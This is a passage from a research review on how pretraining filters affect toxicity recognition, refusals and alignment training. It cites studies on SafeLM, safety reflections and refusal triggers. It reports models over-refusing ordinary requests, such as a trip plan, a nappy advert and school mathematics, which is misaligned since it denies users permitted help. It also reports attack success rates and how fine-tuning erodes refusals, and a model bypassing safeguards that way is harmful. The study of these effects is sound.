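They measured toxic generation without fine-tuning the models. Each model continued every prompt 25 times, and they recorded whether Perspective scored at least one continuation 0.5 or higher. The unfiltered C4 model produced at least one such continuation for 42% of harmless prompts and 85% of toxic ones. If all the harmless prompts were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, the 42% would mean that about 2% of individual continuations were toxic. Another test used prompts that mention gender, race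 or religion.

The results below are percentage changes relative to the unfiltered model, averaged over the tests. For example, an identification result of −1.8 on C4 means the average score fell from 88.9% to 87.3%.

### Removing toxic documents

| Filter | C4: text left | C4: identification | C4: toxic generation | Pile: text left | Pile: identification | Pile: toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
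| Perspective, threshold 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | 99% | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | 97% | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | 91% | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | 81% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | 60% | −2.7 | −31.1 |
| C4's word list | 79% | −1.8 | −25.6 | 71% | −1.6 | −28.0 |

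Filtering reduces toxic generation much more than it reduces the model's ability to identify toxicity. Filtering C4 at a threshold of 0.5 cuts toxic generation by about a third, while the share of text pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order rises from 11% to 13%.

The team trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance. The paper gives two sets of results for the unfiltered C4 model, and they differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, though their averages are almost identical. But in both corpora, models get worse at identifying toxicity every time the threshold gets stricter, and chance alone would rarely produce that pattern.

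The largest loss, 5.2% on C4, comes mostly from two of the four tests. Both use DynaHate, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool a hate speech classifier. On the harder one, the score fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. The model lost less than 2 points on each of the other two tests. On the Pile, the same threshold lowered the score on each DynaHate test by only about 3 points, so part of the C4 loss may be due to chance variation between training runs.

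Most of these filters also remove more text than the toxicity classifiers that developers use. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of C4's text, whereas the three toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested each removed less than 1% of the text they were tested on. The 0.95 threshold is the closest match to those classifiers, and it lowered toxicity identification by 0.5% to 0.7% and hardly changed toxic generation. A developer who filters that lightly would probably see little of either effect.

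C4's word list is an exception because developers actually used it and it removed 21% of the text. It removed less than 8% of the documents, so the removed documents must be much longer than average.

Toxicity filters also made the models worse at tasks unrelated to toxicity. The team fine-tuned the C4 models on one set of questions and tested them on 27 question-answering datasets. Scores fell by 0.7% with a filter threshold of 0.9, and by 2.7% with a threshold of 0.3, which kept 61% of the text.

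### Quality filters and an inverted toxicity filter

Filtering with the quality classifier improved toxicity identification, even though it removed a lot of text. The strictest setting discarded 54% of C4, and identification rose by 1.8%. Question answering also improved, by about 1% to 3% depending on the setting.

Toxic generation also rose, by 7% to 11%. One possible reason is that high-quality text is often more toxic than low-quality text. In C4, the documents that Perspective rated most toxic scored 1.2 times the average for quality. Books are the clearest case in the Pile, with high quality scores and 3.5 times the average toxicity. But this can't be the whole explanation, because toxic generation also rose by 9.7% when the team removed the highest-quality documents instead. The size of the increase is uncertain, since the strictest quality filter raised toxic generation by only about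 4% when measured against the paper's other set of results for the unfiltered model.

Longpre and colleagues also inverted the toxicity filter, removing the 8% of C4's text that Perspective rated least toxic. Toxicity identification rose by 1.4% and toxic generation by 15.6%. They recommend this method for models meant to recognise toxicity, and describe its identification results as the best. Its average of 90.1% was the highest among the toxicity filters, but the strictest quality filter averaged 90.3%.

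The 1.4% gain may not come from extra exposure to abuse. Removing 8% of the text increases the share of everything else by only about a twelfth, so documents scoring above 0.5 went from 24% of the text to 26%. Question answering also improved, by 1.6%, which suggests that much of the removed text was not very useful.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that pretraining should aim for a model that identifies toxicity well, because developers have other ways to curb toxic writing afterwards. This argument is reasonable for a company that controls its finished model, provided those later methods work. It is weaker for open-weight base models, which people can use without those methods.

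### Removing whole sources

The team removed each of the nine groups of sources from the Pile in turn. The table gives the share of text removed each time and the effect on the model.

| Source removed | Share of text | Identification | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −1.9 | −2.1 | −4.9 |
| Pages linked from Reddit (open web) | 6.9% | −1.5 | −5.2 | −1.4 |
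| Books | 6.9% | −1.3 | −6.2 | −2.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4 | +4.2 | −0.4 |
| Legal documents | 9.0% | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| Biomedical papers | 14.9% | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Other academic papers | 12.9% | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Subtitles, chat and email | 1.2% | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

Removing books, the open web pages or Common Crawl lowered both toxicity identification and toxic generation, as the toxicity filters did. But a source's average toxicity doesn't predict the size of the effect very well. Books are far more toxic than the open web pages, which are only 1.2 times as toxic as the Pile average, yet removing the open web pages lowered identification slightly more.

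Removing Wikipedia made the model write more toxic text. Wikipedia's articles are calm in tone and have about 0.6 times the Pile's average toxicity, so a model may learn to write more politely from them. But Wikipedia is only 2% of the corpus, and this result comes from one run. On the test with prompts about gender, race and religion, the margins of error for the models trained without each source in the table all overlap with the full model's.

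On the Pile, document-level filters reduced toxic generation more than source-level filters did, relative to the loss in toxicity identification. Removing books lowered toxic generation by 6.2% and toxicity identification by 1.3%. Filtering documents with Perspective at a threshold of 0.9 lowered them by 9.2% and 0.9%, while removing less than half as much text.

This isn't a fair test of source-level filtering, because nobody would remove all books to reduce abuse. A blocklist of abusive forums would target toxicity much more precisely. The Pile couldn't have provided a good test of such a blocklist, because its makers had already left out some sources they considered too toxic or explicit.

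We can only infer how an ordinary domain blocklist would affect a model's ability to recognise toxicity. It would probably make little difference to scores on the identification tests, because the public lists mostly target pornography and the tests cover insults and hate. A long list of hateful sites might have an effect closer to that of a toxicity classifier, but it would not remove abuse posted on general platforms.

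### Could the loss of text explain the results?

A model trained on a filtered corpus might do worse simply because it has less text to learn from. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility for the loss in question answering, and their training settings and results allow some checks.

Every model trained for 88,064 steps, each using 4,096 sequences of up to 512 tokens, for a total of about 185 billion tokens. Unfiltered C4 has 226 billion tokens, and filtering at a threshold of 0.7 leaves 194 billion, which is still more than the model could read in training. Filtering at this threshold therefore changed which text the model read without reducing the amount, yet toxicity identification fell by 1.6%.

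The other filters also count against the explanation. The strictest quality filter left only 103 billion tokens, so the model went through the text almost twice during training, but toxicity identification improved. Removing code cut the Pile by 19%, and removing biomedical papers cut it by 15%, but neither changed identification by more than 0.2%.

Removing the biomedical papers lowered question-answering performance by 1.4%, the same as removing the open web pages. But toxicity identification fell by 0.2% without the biomedical papers and by 1.5% without the web pages. The model therefore seems to learn something from the open web pages about recognising abuse that isn't just general ability.

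*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a more direct control using very small models. Researchers removed every toxic sentence from a corpus, about 3.4% of the total, and compared the result with removing the same number of harmless sentences. Both removals lowered general performance slightly and by similar amounts, but only removing the toxic sentences produced the full reduction in social bias. The experiment measured bias rather than the ability to recognise toxicity, so it supports using this kind of control more than it supports a conclusion about recognition. Nobody seems to have run the same control on a large model's ability to recognise toxicity.

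### Perspective as both filter and judge

The main experiment used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to score the text the models generated. Many of the prompts' toxicity labels also came from Perspective. This circularity makes the toxic generation scores hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the identification scores, which come from datasets with their own labels.

Let F mean that Perspective flags a continuation, and H that people would find it harmful. The test measures

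P(F) = P(F and H) + P(F and not H).

A developer wants to know P(H), the probability that the model's output is harmful, which includes harmful text that Perspective misses. Filtering training data with Perspective can lower P(F), the probability that Perspective flags the output, by reducing how often the model writes harmless text that Perspective wrongly flags. Filtering this way does little to reduce harmful text that Perspective doesn't flag.

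Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations, of which 40 are harmful. Perspective flags 20 of the harmful ones and 10 harmless ones. If filtering the training text halves both kinds of flagged continuation but leaves the 20 harmful ones that Perspective misses, flags fall by 50%, from 30 to 15, while harmful continuations fall by only 25%, from 40 to 30. These numbers are invented, but Mendu and colleagues found that Perspective missed about half of the toxic pages in their expert-labelled sample.

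The Jigsaw-trained classifier in Ghimire's test rated AAL tweets as more toxic than WME tweets. If Perspective has a similar bias, a model that learns to write less AAL will score as less toxic even if the opinions in its text are the same.

The word list provides a partial check because it doesn't use Perspective to choose documents, although Perspective gives high toxicity scores to many of the words on the list. Filtering with the word list reduced toxic generation on C4 by 25.6%, compared with 35.0% for the Perspective filter that removed a similar amount of text. So filtering seems to reduce toxic generation, though perhaps by less than the Perspective filter's results suggest.

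Ideally, people or a different classifier would grade the same models' output. Longpre and colleagues could not release the models, so other researchers would have to train new ones.

### Why might a model need to read abuse to recognise it?

A base model is trained to predict text, so it learns about insults when doing so helps it predict the next words. Suppose a comment contains an insult, and the reply asks everyone to keep the discussion civil. A model that detects the insult can predict the reply better, so training reinforces the detection. If filters remove most such exchanges, training does less to teach the model the difference between an insult and a friendly joke.

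Vocabulary is another possible reason, since some slurs and coded phrases look harmless to anyone who doesn't know them. In the C4 experiment, the word list and the Perspective filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed similar amounts of text, and both lowered identification by 1.8%. We might have expected the word list to lower it more, because a word list removes the news reports and dictionary entries that explain a slur along with the abuse that uses it, while a toxicity classifier might keep some of the explanations. Fine-tuning may have taught the models whatever vocabulary they lacked.

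Another explanation concerns how models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. This is called superposition. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure the overlap of concept *i* with the others as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

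where each *v* is a direction of length 1. If E is 0, the concept has a direction of its own. If toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with informal writing, a detector that looked only along the toxicity direction would react strongly to harmless chat.

Li and colleagues trained tiny models that had to fit 12 artificial patterns into 4 dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and adding examples of a rare pattern reduced its overlap towards the average. The artificial patterns are far simpler than toxicity, so the experiment shows only that the explanation is possible. The explanation is consistent with the team's result with 1-billion-parameter models, which got better at detecting toxicity as the team added text from the forum 4chan to a fixed amount of C4.

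Filtering may suit some goals better than others for the same reason. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models without the unwanted knowledge, and that this safeguard resisted later tampering. *Deep Ignorance* also asks why filtering has not worked as well against toxicity. One reason may be that developers need a model to know what an insult is, even though they are happy for it to know nothing about making a pathogen.

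### Later experiments

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) come closest to a replication in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They started from OLMo 1B, an open model pretrained on Dolma's filtered text. For the last 4 billion tokens of training, they replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that fail Dolma's toxicity filter. Adding toxic text back should have roughly the opposite effect of filtering it out.

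Wang and colleagues used linear probes to measure how well each model recognised toxicity. These are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations and leave the model unchanged. The researchers trained the probes on 8,000 online comments and tested them on 2,000 more. The original model, with no added Reddit text, recognised toxicity worst and wrote the least toxic text. The model trained on all the added text recognised toxicity better and wrote significantly more toxic text.

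A third model received only the harmless sentences from the Reddit documents, and it was no better than the original at recognising toxicity. This suggests that the toxic sentences, rather than Reddit's style or subjects, improve recognition. The comparison is imperfect because this model received less than half as much Reddit text. But in a further test with one run per setting, recognition kept improving as the team increased the toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens.

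Another of their models was given the toxic sentences as context but was not trained to predict them. It recognised toxicity even better than the model trained to predict them, which fits the idea that a model learns about insults partly by predicting what follows them.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on labelled examples before testing it. This may have taught the filtered models much of what they had missed, so the gap before fine-tuning could be larger. In their 2023 preprint, they say they can't establish how well their findings apply to models that people only prompt, though they suspect a strong correlation. Wang and colleagues found a difference without fine-tuning the models. When they trained the models to follow instructions, all of them got better at recognising toxicity, so later training may recover some of the ability lost to filtering.

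*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest related experiment, in which models with 1.7 billion parameters were trained on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on text that a document-level filter had classified as safe. The others were also trained on refusal examples and on harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the dangers, either from the start or after an initial stage of safe text only. A linear probe separated safe pages from unsafe ones slightly better when the model had started on this material earlier.

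This result agrees with the other experiments but doesn't test the same thing, because the models were trained on rewritten pages instead of the original abuse, and "unsafe" covers much more than toxicity. Models that started training on the rewritten text earlier also trained on more of it, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate.

None of these later studies contradicts Longpre and colleagues, but no one seems to have repeated their comparison with much larger models. The effect could be smaller in current models because they train on far more text. If 0.1% of the text is still toxic after filtering, a training set of 185 billion tokens contains 185 million toxic ones, and a set of 10 trillion contains 10 billion. Wang and colleagues saw an improvement after adding only 34 million tokens of clearly toxic text and 81 million of possibly toxic text. A large model might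 therefore get enough examples from the toxic text the filter misses.

Larger models may also be more sensitive to the content of their training text. When Longpre and colleagues varied the age of the text instead of its toxicity, a one-year mismatch between training text and test lowered scores by an average of 0.41 for their 1.5-billion-parameter models and 0.08 for their 20-million-parameter models. They didn't report toxicity results for the smaller models, so their study doesn't show whether the loss in toxicity identification grows or shrinks with model size.

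## Does filtering change what a model refuses?

Filtering might make refusals less accurate, because an assistant has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it, and removing toxic text makes models slightly worse at recognising toxicity. But there is also an argument that filtering should make refusals more accurate, at least when it removes a whole subject.

One prediction is that a model that has never read about a subject can't recognise requests about it. Similarly, someone who has never heard of a poison may see nothing wrong with a question about how to make it. If the prediction is right, developers should let the model learn the subject and then teach it when to refuse.

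The opposite prediction is that removing a subject makes it easy to single out. The training text covers almost everything else, so a question about the missing subject looks unlike that text. Post-training would then only have to teach the model to refuse unfamiliar questions.

### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering changes what a model refuses by removing medical content from the training data. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for unwanted knowledge and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments and virology, but not psychology, public health or pregnancy.

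They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and compared three methods with no filter at all:

- Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical.
- Token masking keeps the page and lets the model read the medical words as context, but doesn't train it to predict them.
- Token removal also hides the medical words from the model by replacing each with the same placeholder.

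All three methods filter text by its content, so the experiment has no source-level filter. The two token methods work like a document-level filter applied to parts of a page.

Filtering by document discards a lot of ordinary text and still leaves some medical text in. The document classifier labelled 18% of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Medical words also appeared on 77% of all pages.

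To measure how much medicine a model had failed to learn, Rathi and Radford calculated a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computation *C* predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount *C*′. The slowdown is

*C* / *C*′.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

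The figure of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation. The team gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grows roughly with the square of model size, and the largest model used about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any they trained. The figure of 30 is well within the range they trained, and the gap between the methods is too large for the extrapolation to matter much.

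Models trained on filtered text scored near chance on two medical exams. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with token masking gave bullying and social media as causes. The token methods slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. The missing knowledge was also fairly hard to restore. Restoring it with medical papers took 13 times as much text after token removal as after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

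### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

For the refusal test, Rathi and Radford used the 1.8-billion-parameter models, which they had already trained to chat. They trained these models to decline common health questions in one sentence while still answering ordinary instructions. They then tested the models on new examples of both kinds and used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to identify the refusals. They repeated the refusal training three times.

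| Filter | Refusals of health questions (correct) | Refusals of ordinary instructions (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Token removal | Twice the baseline rate | No notable increase |
| Token masking | Slightly below the baseline rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than ordinary instructions | Nearly as often as health questions |

The token removal results support the second prediction, since the model with the least medical knowledge was the best at refusing medical questions. The document-filtered model did worst. It learned to refuse, but barely distinguished the questions it should refuse from those it should answer.

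Since the filtered model refused twice as often, the unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions, although it was trained to refuse all of them. More refusal training might have closed the gap between the models.

The result for document filtering depends on how the model has to refuse. In a second version of the test, the models learned to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. Token removal still did best, but document filtering did only slightly worse than the baseline and caused few refusals of ordinary instructions. Document filtering therefore does not always cause severe over-refusal.

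Rathi and Radford suggest that the models learn to distinguish tokens they have been trained on from tokens they haven't. That would explain why the effect differs from the one on toxicity. Medicine has thousands of terms of its own, whereas most abuse consists of ordinary words, which a model will have seen in other contexts even if a filter removed every insult.

The same explanation may account for the weak result of document filtering, though the experiment doesn't test this. The filter kept some pages containing medical text and dropped some containing ordinary text, so a question's unfamiliarity to the model would be a poor guide to whether it was medical.

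Being unfamiliar with a subject also doesn't help a model separate good requests from bad ones within it. Rathi and Radford used linear probes to test how well small models could distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Models trained with the token methods did much worse than the unfiltered model or the one trained with document filtering. The refusal test didn't reveal this weakness because the models were supposed to refuse every health question. A real assistant would need to make this kind of distinction to decline a question about spreading a disease but answer one about avoiding it.

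A blocklist of medical websites would probably behave more like document filtering than token removal. It would leave in discussions of illness on forums, news sites and personal blogs, so the model would still be fairly familiar with medicine.

### SafeLM

Developers can also add text that shows the model how to respond to harmful material. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* to build SafeLM, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, using the higher of two scores, one from a language model and one from a small classifier. This strict document-level filter catches more harmful pages but also flags some harmless ones.

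They then used the flagged pages in four ways:

- Rewriting: a language model turned harmful pages into text that explains the harm, in formats such as lessons and podcasts. An image-gallery page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a parent's conversation with a child about racism.
- Refusals: the worst pages, with scores of 4 and 5, became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person politely declines.
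- Moral education: those dialogues in turn became articles about why the behavior is wrong.
- Tags: a special marker appears at random places in unsafe text, in 5% of positions. When the finished model writes, a search method called SafeBeam looks at several possible continuations and discards the half that are most likely to lead to the marker.

After post-training, both SafeLM and a model pretrained in the standard way refused nearly all direct harmful requests. Differences appeared when the researchers trained the assistants further on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but known to weaken refusals. The table shows how often models with different pretraining text then complied with harmful requests. From the third row on, each row adds one ingredient to the row above.

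| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| No safety filter | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the model 5 points more compliant with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them, which matches the first of the two predictions. This is the most direct comparison between a filtered and an unfiltered model on harmful requests, but they report no repeated training runs, and a 5-point difference could be due to variation between runs. The "unfiltered" text was also mostly FineWeb-Edu, so a quality filter had already removed much of the worst material.

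The additions had larger effects. Rewriting lowered compliance by 10.2 points, adding refusals lowered it by 8.5, moral education by 5.1, and tags by about 12. The paper describes moral education as the largest gain, but by these figures it is the smallest. This may be partly because the earlier additions had already taught the model much of the same lesson. Tags worked much better when introduced in pretraining than in post-training. A model first trained on them in post-training still complied about 30% of the time.

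In related experiments, Sam and colleagues, some of whom built SafeLM, also found that training on safe text alone prepares a model poorly for harmful prompts. Of their base models, the one trained only on safe pages was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt. They had no unfiltered model for comparison, so the result is better evidence that the rewritten pages and refusals in the other models' training data helped than that filtering did harm.

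### Does SafeLM refuse too much?

Maini and colleagues gave SafeLM 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found that safety pretraining, if anything, made it more helpful. In their introduction, however, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found more of a problem with refusals when they tested SafeLM on ordinary requests. SafeLM refused to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style because this would not be "culturally appropriate". It also refused to write an advertisement for nappies because they were a children's product.

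| Model | Helpful answers to 300 ordinary requests | Exact instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 93.7% | 27.4% |
| SafeLM | 88.7% | 13.1% |
| Pretraining with safety reflections | 96.0% | 28.1% |

The 5-point gap in helpful answers between SafeLM and the standard model amounts to 15 requests, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The second test checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as avoiding commas. Li and colleagues attribute SafeLM's low score on it to over-refusal. A judge preferred SafeLM's answers to a set of reference answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the standard model, so SafeLM was not simply a weaker model.

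These results can't show whether filtering caused the over-refusal, because SafeLM differed from the standard model in other ways too. Its pretraining data included thousands of invented refusals, and its post-training data and amount of pretraining text were also different. The invented refusals seem a more likely cause than the filtering.

The third row of the table shows the method Li and colleagues propose. They divide the pretraining text into segments of up to 100 words, and a small safety classifier classifies each one as safe or unsafe. After each segment they insert a short "safety reflection", which gives the verdict and, for unsafe text, the type of harm. They follow each unsafe verdict with an end-of-text marker, so the model learns to stop when it classifies its own text as unsafe. The method uses a document-level classifier to label text that a filter would have deleted.

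The method affects base models, before any post-training. On prompts that begin a harmful text for the model to complete, the attack success rate was 9.89% with standard pretraining and 2.92% with safety reflections. It fell to 1.01% in a version that also added a short hint about how each segment connects to the next. These rates are hard to compare across studies. Li and colleagues used the prompts that Maini and colleagues had built for this test, but Maini and colleagues reported a rate of 44% for their own standard base model.

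Reflections in pretraining did little for the finished assistant unless post-training used them too. One attack that manipulates the model's input succeeded 64% of the time without reflections, 65% with reflections only in pretraining, 18% with reflections only in post-training, and 7% with both. This protection depends on the developer controlling any further training and how the model runs, which isn't possible for an open-weight model. Harmless further training raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to 21%, and hostile training raised it from 7% to 80%.

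### When safe text teaches unsafe answers

Li and colleagues also tested whether a perfect filter would be enough, using a made-up world of drugs and their effects. Some texts go from a drug to its effect, and others go from an effect to a drug that causes it. A text counts as harmful only if it starts from a dangerous effect and names a drug to produce it. Warnings about a drug's side effects count as safe because patients need them.

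Because the researchers generated every text, they could filter without mistakes. They trained models with 135 million parameters, taught them to refuse the harmful questions, and then attacked the models.

| Pretraining text | Success of an input attack | Success after harmless further training | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Harmful texts rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
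| Every text about a dangerous effect removed | Near 0% | Near 0% | 53.9% |
| Harmful texts removed, reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The models worked out harmful answers from harmless facts. For example, a model that has read warnings about which drugs cause heart failure can often use them to answer a question about how to cause it. Removing the warnings as well prevents this, but the model then can't answer many legitimate questions.

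Reversal is unusually easy in the artificial world because a harmful answer is a single fact stated in reverse. Real harmful instructions often take many steps, and a model may not be able to assemble them from safe pages. Still, the result gives one reason why removing only harmful pages may leave a model able to give many harmful answers, which post-training would then have to teach it to refuse.

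### How harmless words come to trigger refusals

Most over-refusal probably starts in post-training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced it to the examples that teach a model to refuse. For instance, a request for help making a video of fake customer reviews contains a harmful idea, but also the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". If a training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model may also learn to refuse the harmless phrases, which the paper calls refusal triggers.

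Refusal training of this kind minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · L_harmful + (1 − α) · L_harmless,

where L_harmful is low when the model refuses harmful requests, L_harmless is low when it answers harmless ones, and α sets the balance. With α = 1, the model sees only refusals.

The researchers had a language model strip the harmful intent from the training requests and keep everything else. They then reworded the stripped requests in three steps, each further from the original. They tested a version of Llama 3 that others had modified to remove most of its refusals.

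| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after training, α = 1 | Refused after training, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent stripped | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same details, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Refusals become less common as requests become less similar to the training examples, as expected if the model reacts to surface cues. In a separate test on Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused had internal activations closer to those of the triggers than the ones it answered did.

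If this is right, the harmless examples in post-training should resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues made 248 such examples from the triggers and compared them with about 22,000 general instructions.

| Test on the Llama 3 version | Before refusal training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
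| Harmless requests that sound harmful refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests complied with | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but also led to a few more harmful answers. A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics questions is far more extreme than any assistant in ordinary use, so the size of the improvement may not carry over. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry", which misses refusals with unusual wording and can count a polite answer as a refusal.

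### Could filtering make over-refusal worse?

If a filter removes most harmless discussion of a sensitive subject, the base model trains on few innocent mentions of it. The refusal examples in post-training may then be among the first places where the subject appears often, and the model might learn to treat the subject itself as a reason to refuse. There seems to be no direct test of this hypothesis.

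C4's word list drops medical and legal pages, along with harmless pages that mention gay people. The type of filter could matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 pages use a certain word for a sexual subject, 900 of them harmlessly. A word list containing that word removes all 1,000 pages. A classifier that catches 80% of harmful pages and wrongly drops 2% of harmless ones leaves 882 harmless pages and 20 harmful ones, so the model still trains mostly on harmless uses of the word.

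A domain blocklist would probably also leave most harmless pages on general websites in the training data. It could still remove harmless discussion on specialist sites, for example if a developer blocked the Toulouse list's separate category for sex education.

Some evidence fits the hypothesis. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models were bad at telling one part of medicine from another, which suggests that a model can't draw fine distinctions within a subject it was barely trained on. Sam and colleagues found that models answered slightly more ordinary harmless requests when their pretraining included rewritten pages and refusal examples from early on than when it added them late or used only safe text. More refusals in pretraining therefore didn't make those models refuse more, perhaps because the rewritten pages also contained harmless ways to discuss sensitive subjects. With SafeBeam,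 however, the earlier start slightly increased over-refusal.

However, filtering may not affect refusals much. The Llama 3 model that refused to do school mathematics was certainly trained on a great deal of mathematics, so familiarity with a subject doesn't prevent over-refusal. And if 248 examples in post-training can change refusal rates by tens of percentage points, they may outweigh any difference that a filter makes. With developers' usual settings, toxicity classifiers also remove less than 1% of text, which leaves most harmless discussion in place.

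### An experiment to compare the filters

None of these studies compares a domain blocklist with a classifier on refusal. A fair test would start from one crawl and make five versions of it:

- one with no harm filter,
- one without the websites on a blocklist,
- one without the pages that a classifier scores as most harmful,
- one without the pages that contain a term from C4's word list,
- one without a random selection of pages.

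Each filtered version of the training data should lose the same number of tokens. Researchers could adjust the classifier's threshold until it removes as many tokens as the blocklist. They would also need to shorten the word list, since the full C4 list removes far more than a blocklist does. A public blocklist may remove too little to change the model measurably, so the experiment should also include a longer blocklist that covers hateful sites as well as pornography.

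The researchers would train several models on each version, with the same total number of tokens. All the models would get the same post-training, except that half would get general harmless examples and half the matched kind that Xue and colleagues used. If a filter increased over-refusal only with general examples, developers could easily fix the problem by using matched examples, without changing the filter.

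The test requests should come in pairs that share a subject and most of their wording, with one harmful and one harmless request in each. A model can score well on harmful requests by refusing everything, so the result to compare is the difference

P(refuse | harmful) − P(refuse | harmless),

together with the two rates themselves. Some subjects should be ones that a filter removed heavily, such as sexual health, and others ones that it hardly touched. If the hypothesis is right, refusals of harmless requests should rise mainly in the first group, and more for the word list than for the random removal.

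The test also needs more requests than these studies used. If a model wrongly refuses about 10% of harmless requests, testing 300 requests per model can reliably detect only increases of about 8 percentage points or more. Detecting an increase of 3 points would take about 1,800 requests per model, or somewhat fewer if every model answers the same ones. People should label at least a sample of the answers, because a judge model trained on data similar to the filter's could make the same mistakes as the filter about which subjects are harmful.

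## Does filtering make later alignment training easier or harder?

Filtering seems to make alignment training harder when it removes examples of something the model must learn to avoid, such as abuse, and easier when it removes facts the model never needs, such as how to make a weapon. "Easier" can mean that the same training leaves the model better behaved, or that the good behavior lasts longer when someone trains the model further. No study seems to have compared models pretrained with and without a domain blocklist on either measure. Most of the evidence concerns document-level filters, and one of the main experiments added a website instead of removing one.

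### Adding 4chan to the training data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues argue that a model pretrained on some toxic text is easier to detoxify afterwards. Their argument starts from superposition, the overlap between concepts described above. Overlap causes trouble for steering, which shifts a model's internal activations along a chosen direction while it writes. If *h* is an activation and *v* is the direction for toxicity, steering away from toxicity replaces *h* with

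h′ = h − αv,

where α is the strength of the shift. If informal writing overlaps with toxicity by 0.8, as in the earlier example, the same step also moves the activation by 0.8α away from informal writing, and the model becomes stiff as well as polite. With an overlap of 0.2, this side effect would be a quarter as large.

Some overlap is unavoidable. If *N* directions share *M* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

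√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

For the team's tiny models, with 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, this comes to 0.43. In practice, the common patterns overlapped by about 0.8 and the rare ones by more. If toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, its direction may also lie close to the directions of more common concepts, and steering would then do more damage.

To test this on real text, the team trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and the team trained two models on each mixture. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so no model lost any harmless text.

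The models trained on 4chan data did develop a somewhat clearer representation of toxicity. Linear probes trained on Toxigen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the C4-only model. The 25% model also had more attention heads (small components of the network) with very accurate probes. The team did not measure overlap in these models, though.

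The researchers then tried several ways of detoxifying the models. Perspective scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The last two columns give each model's loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means worse predictions.

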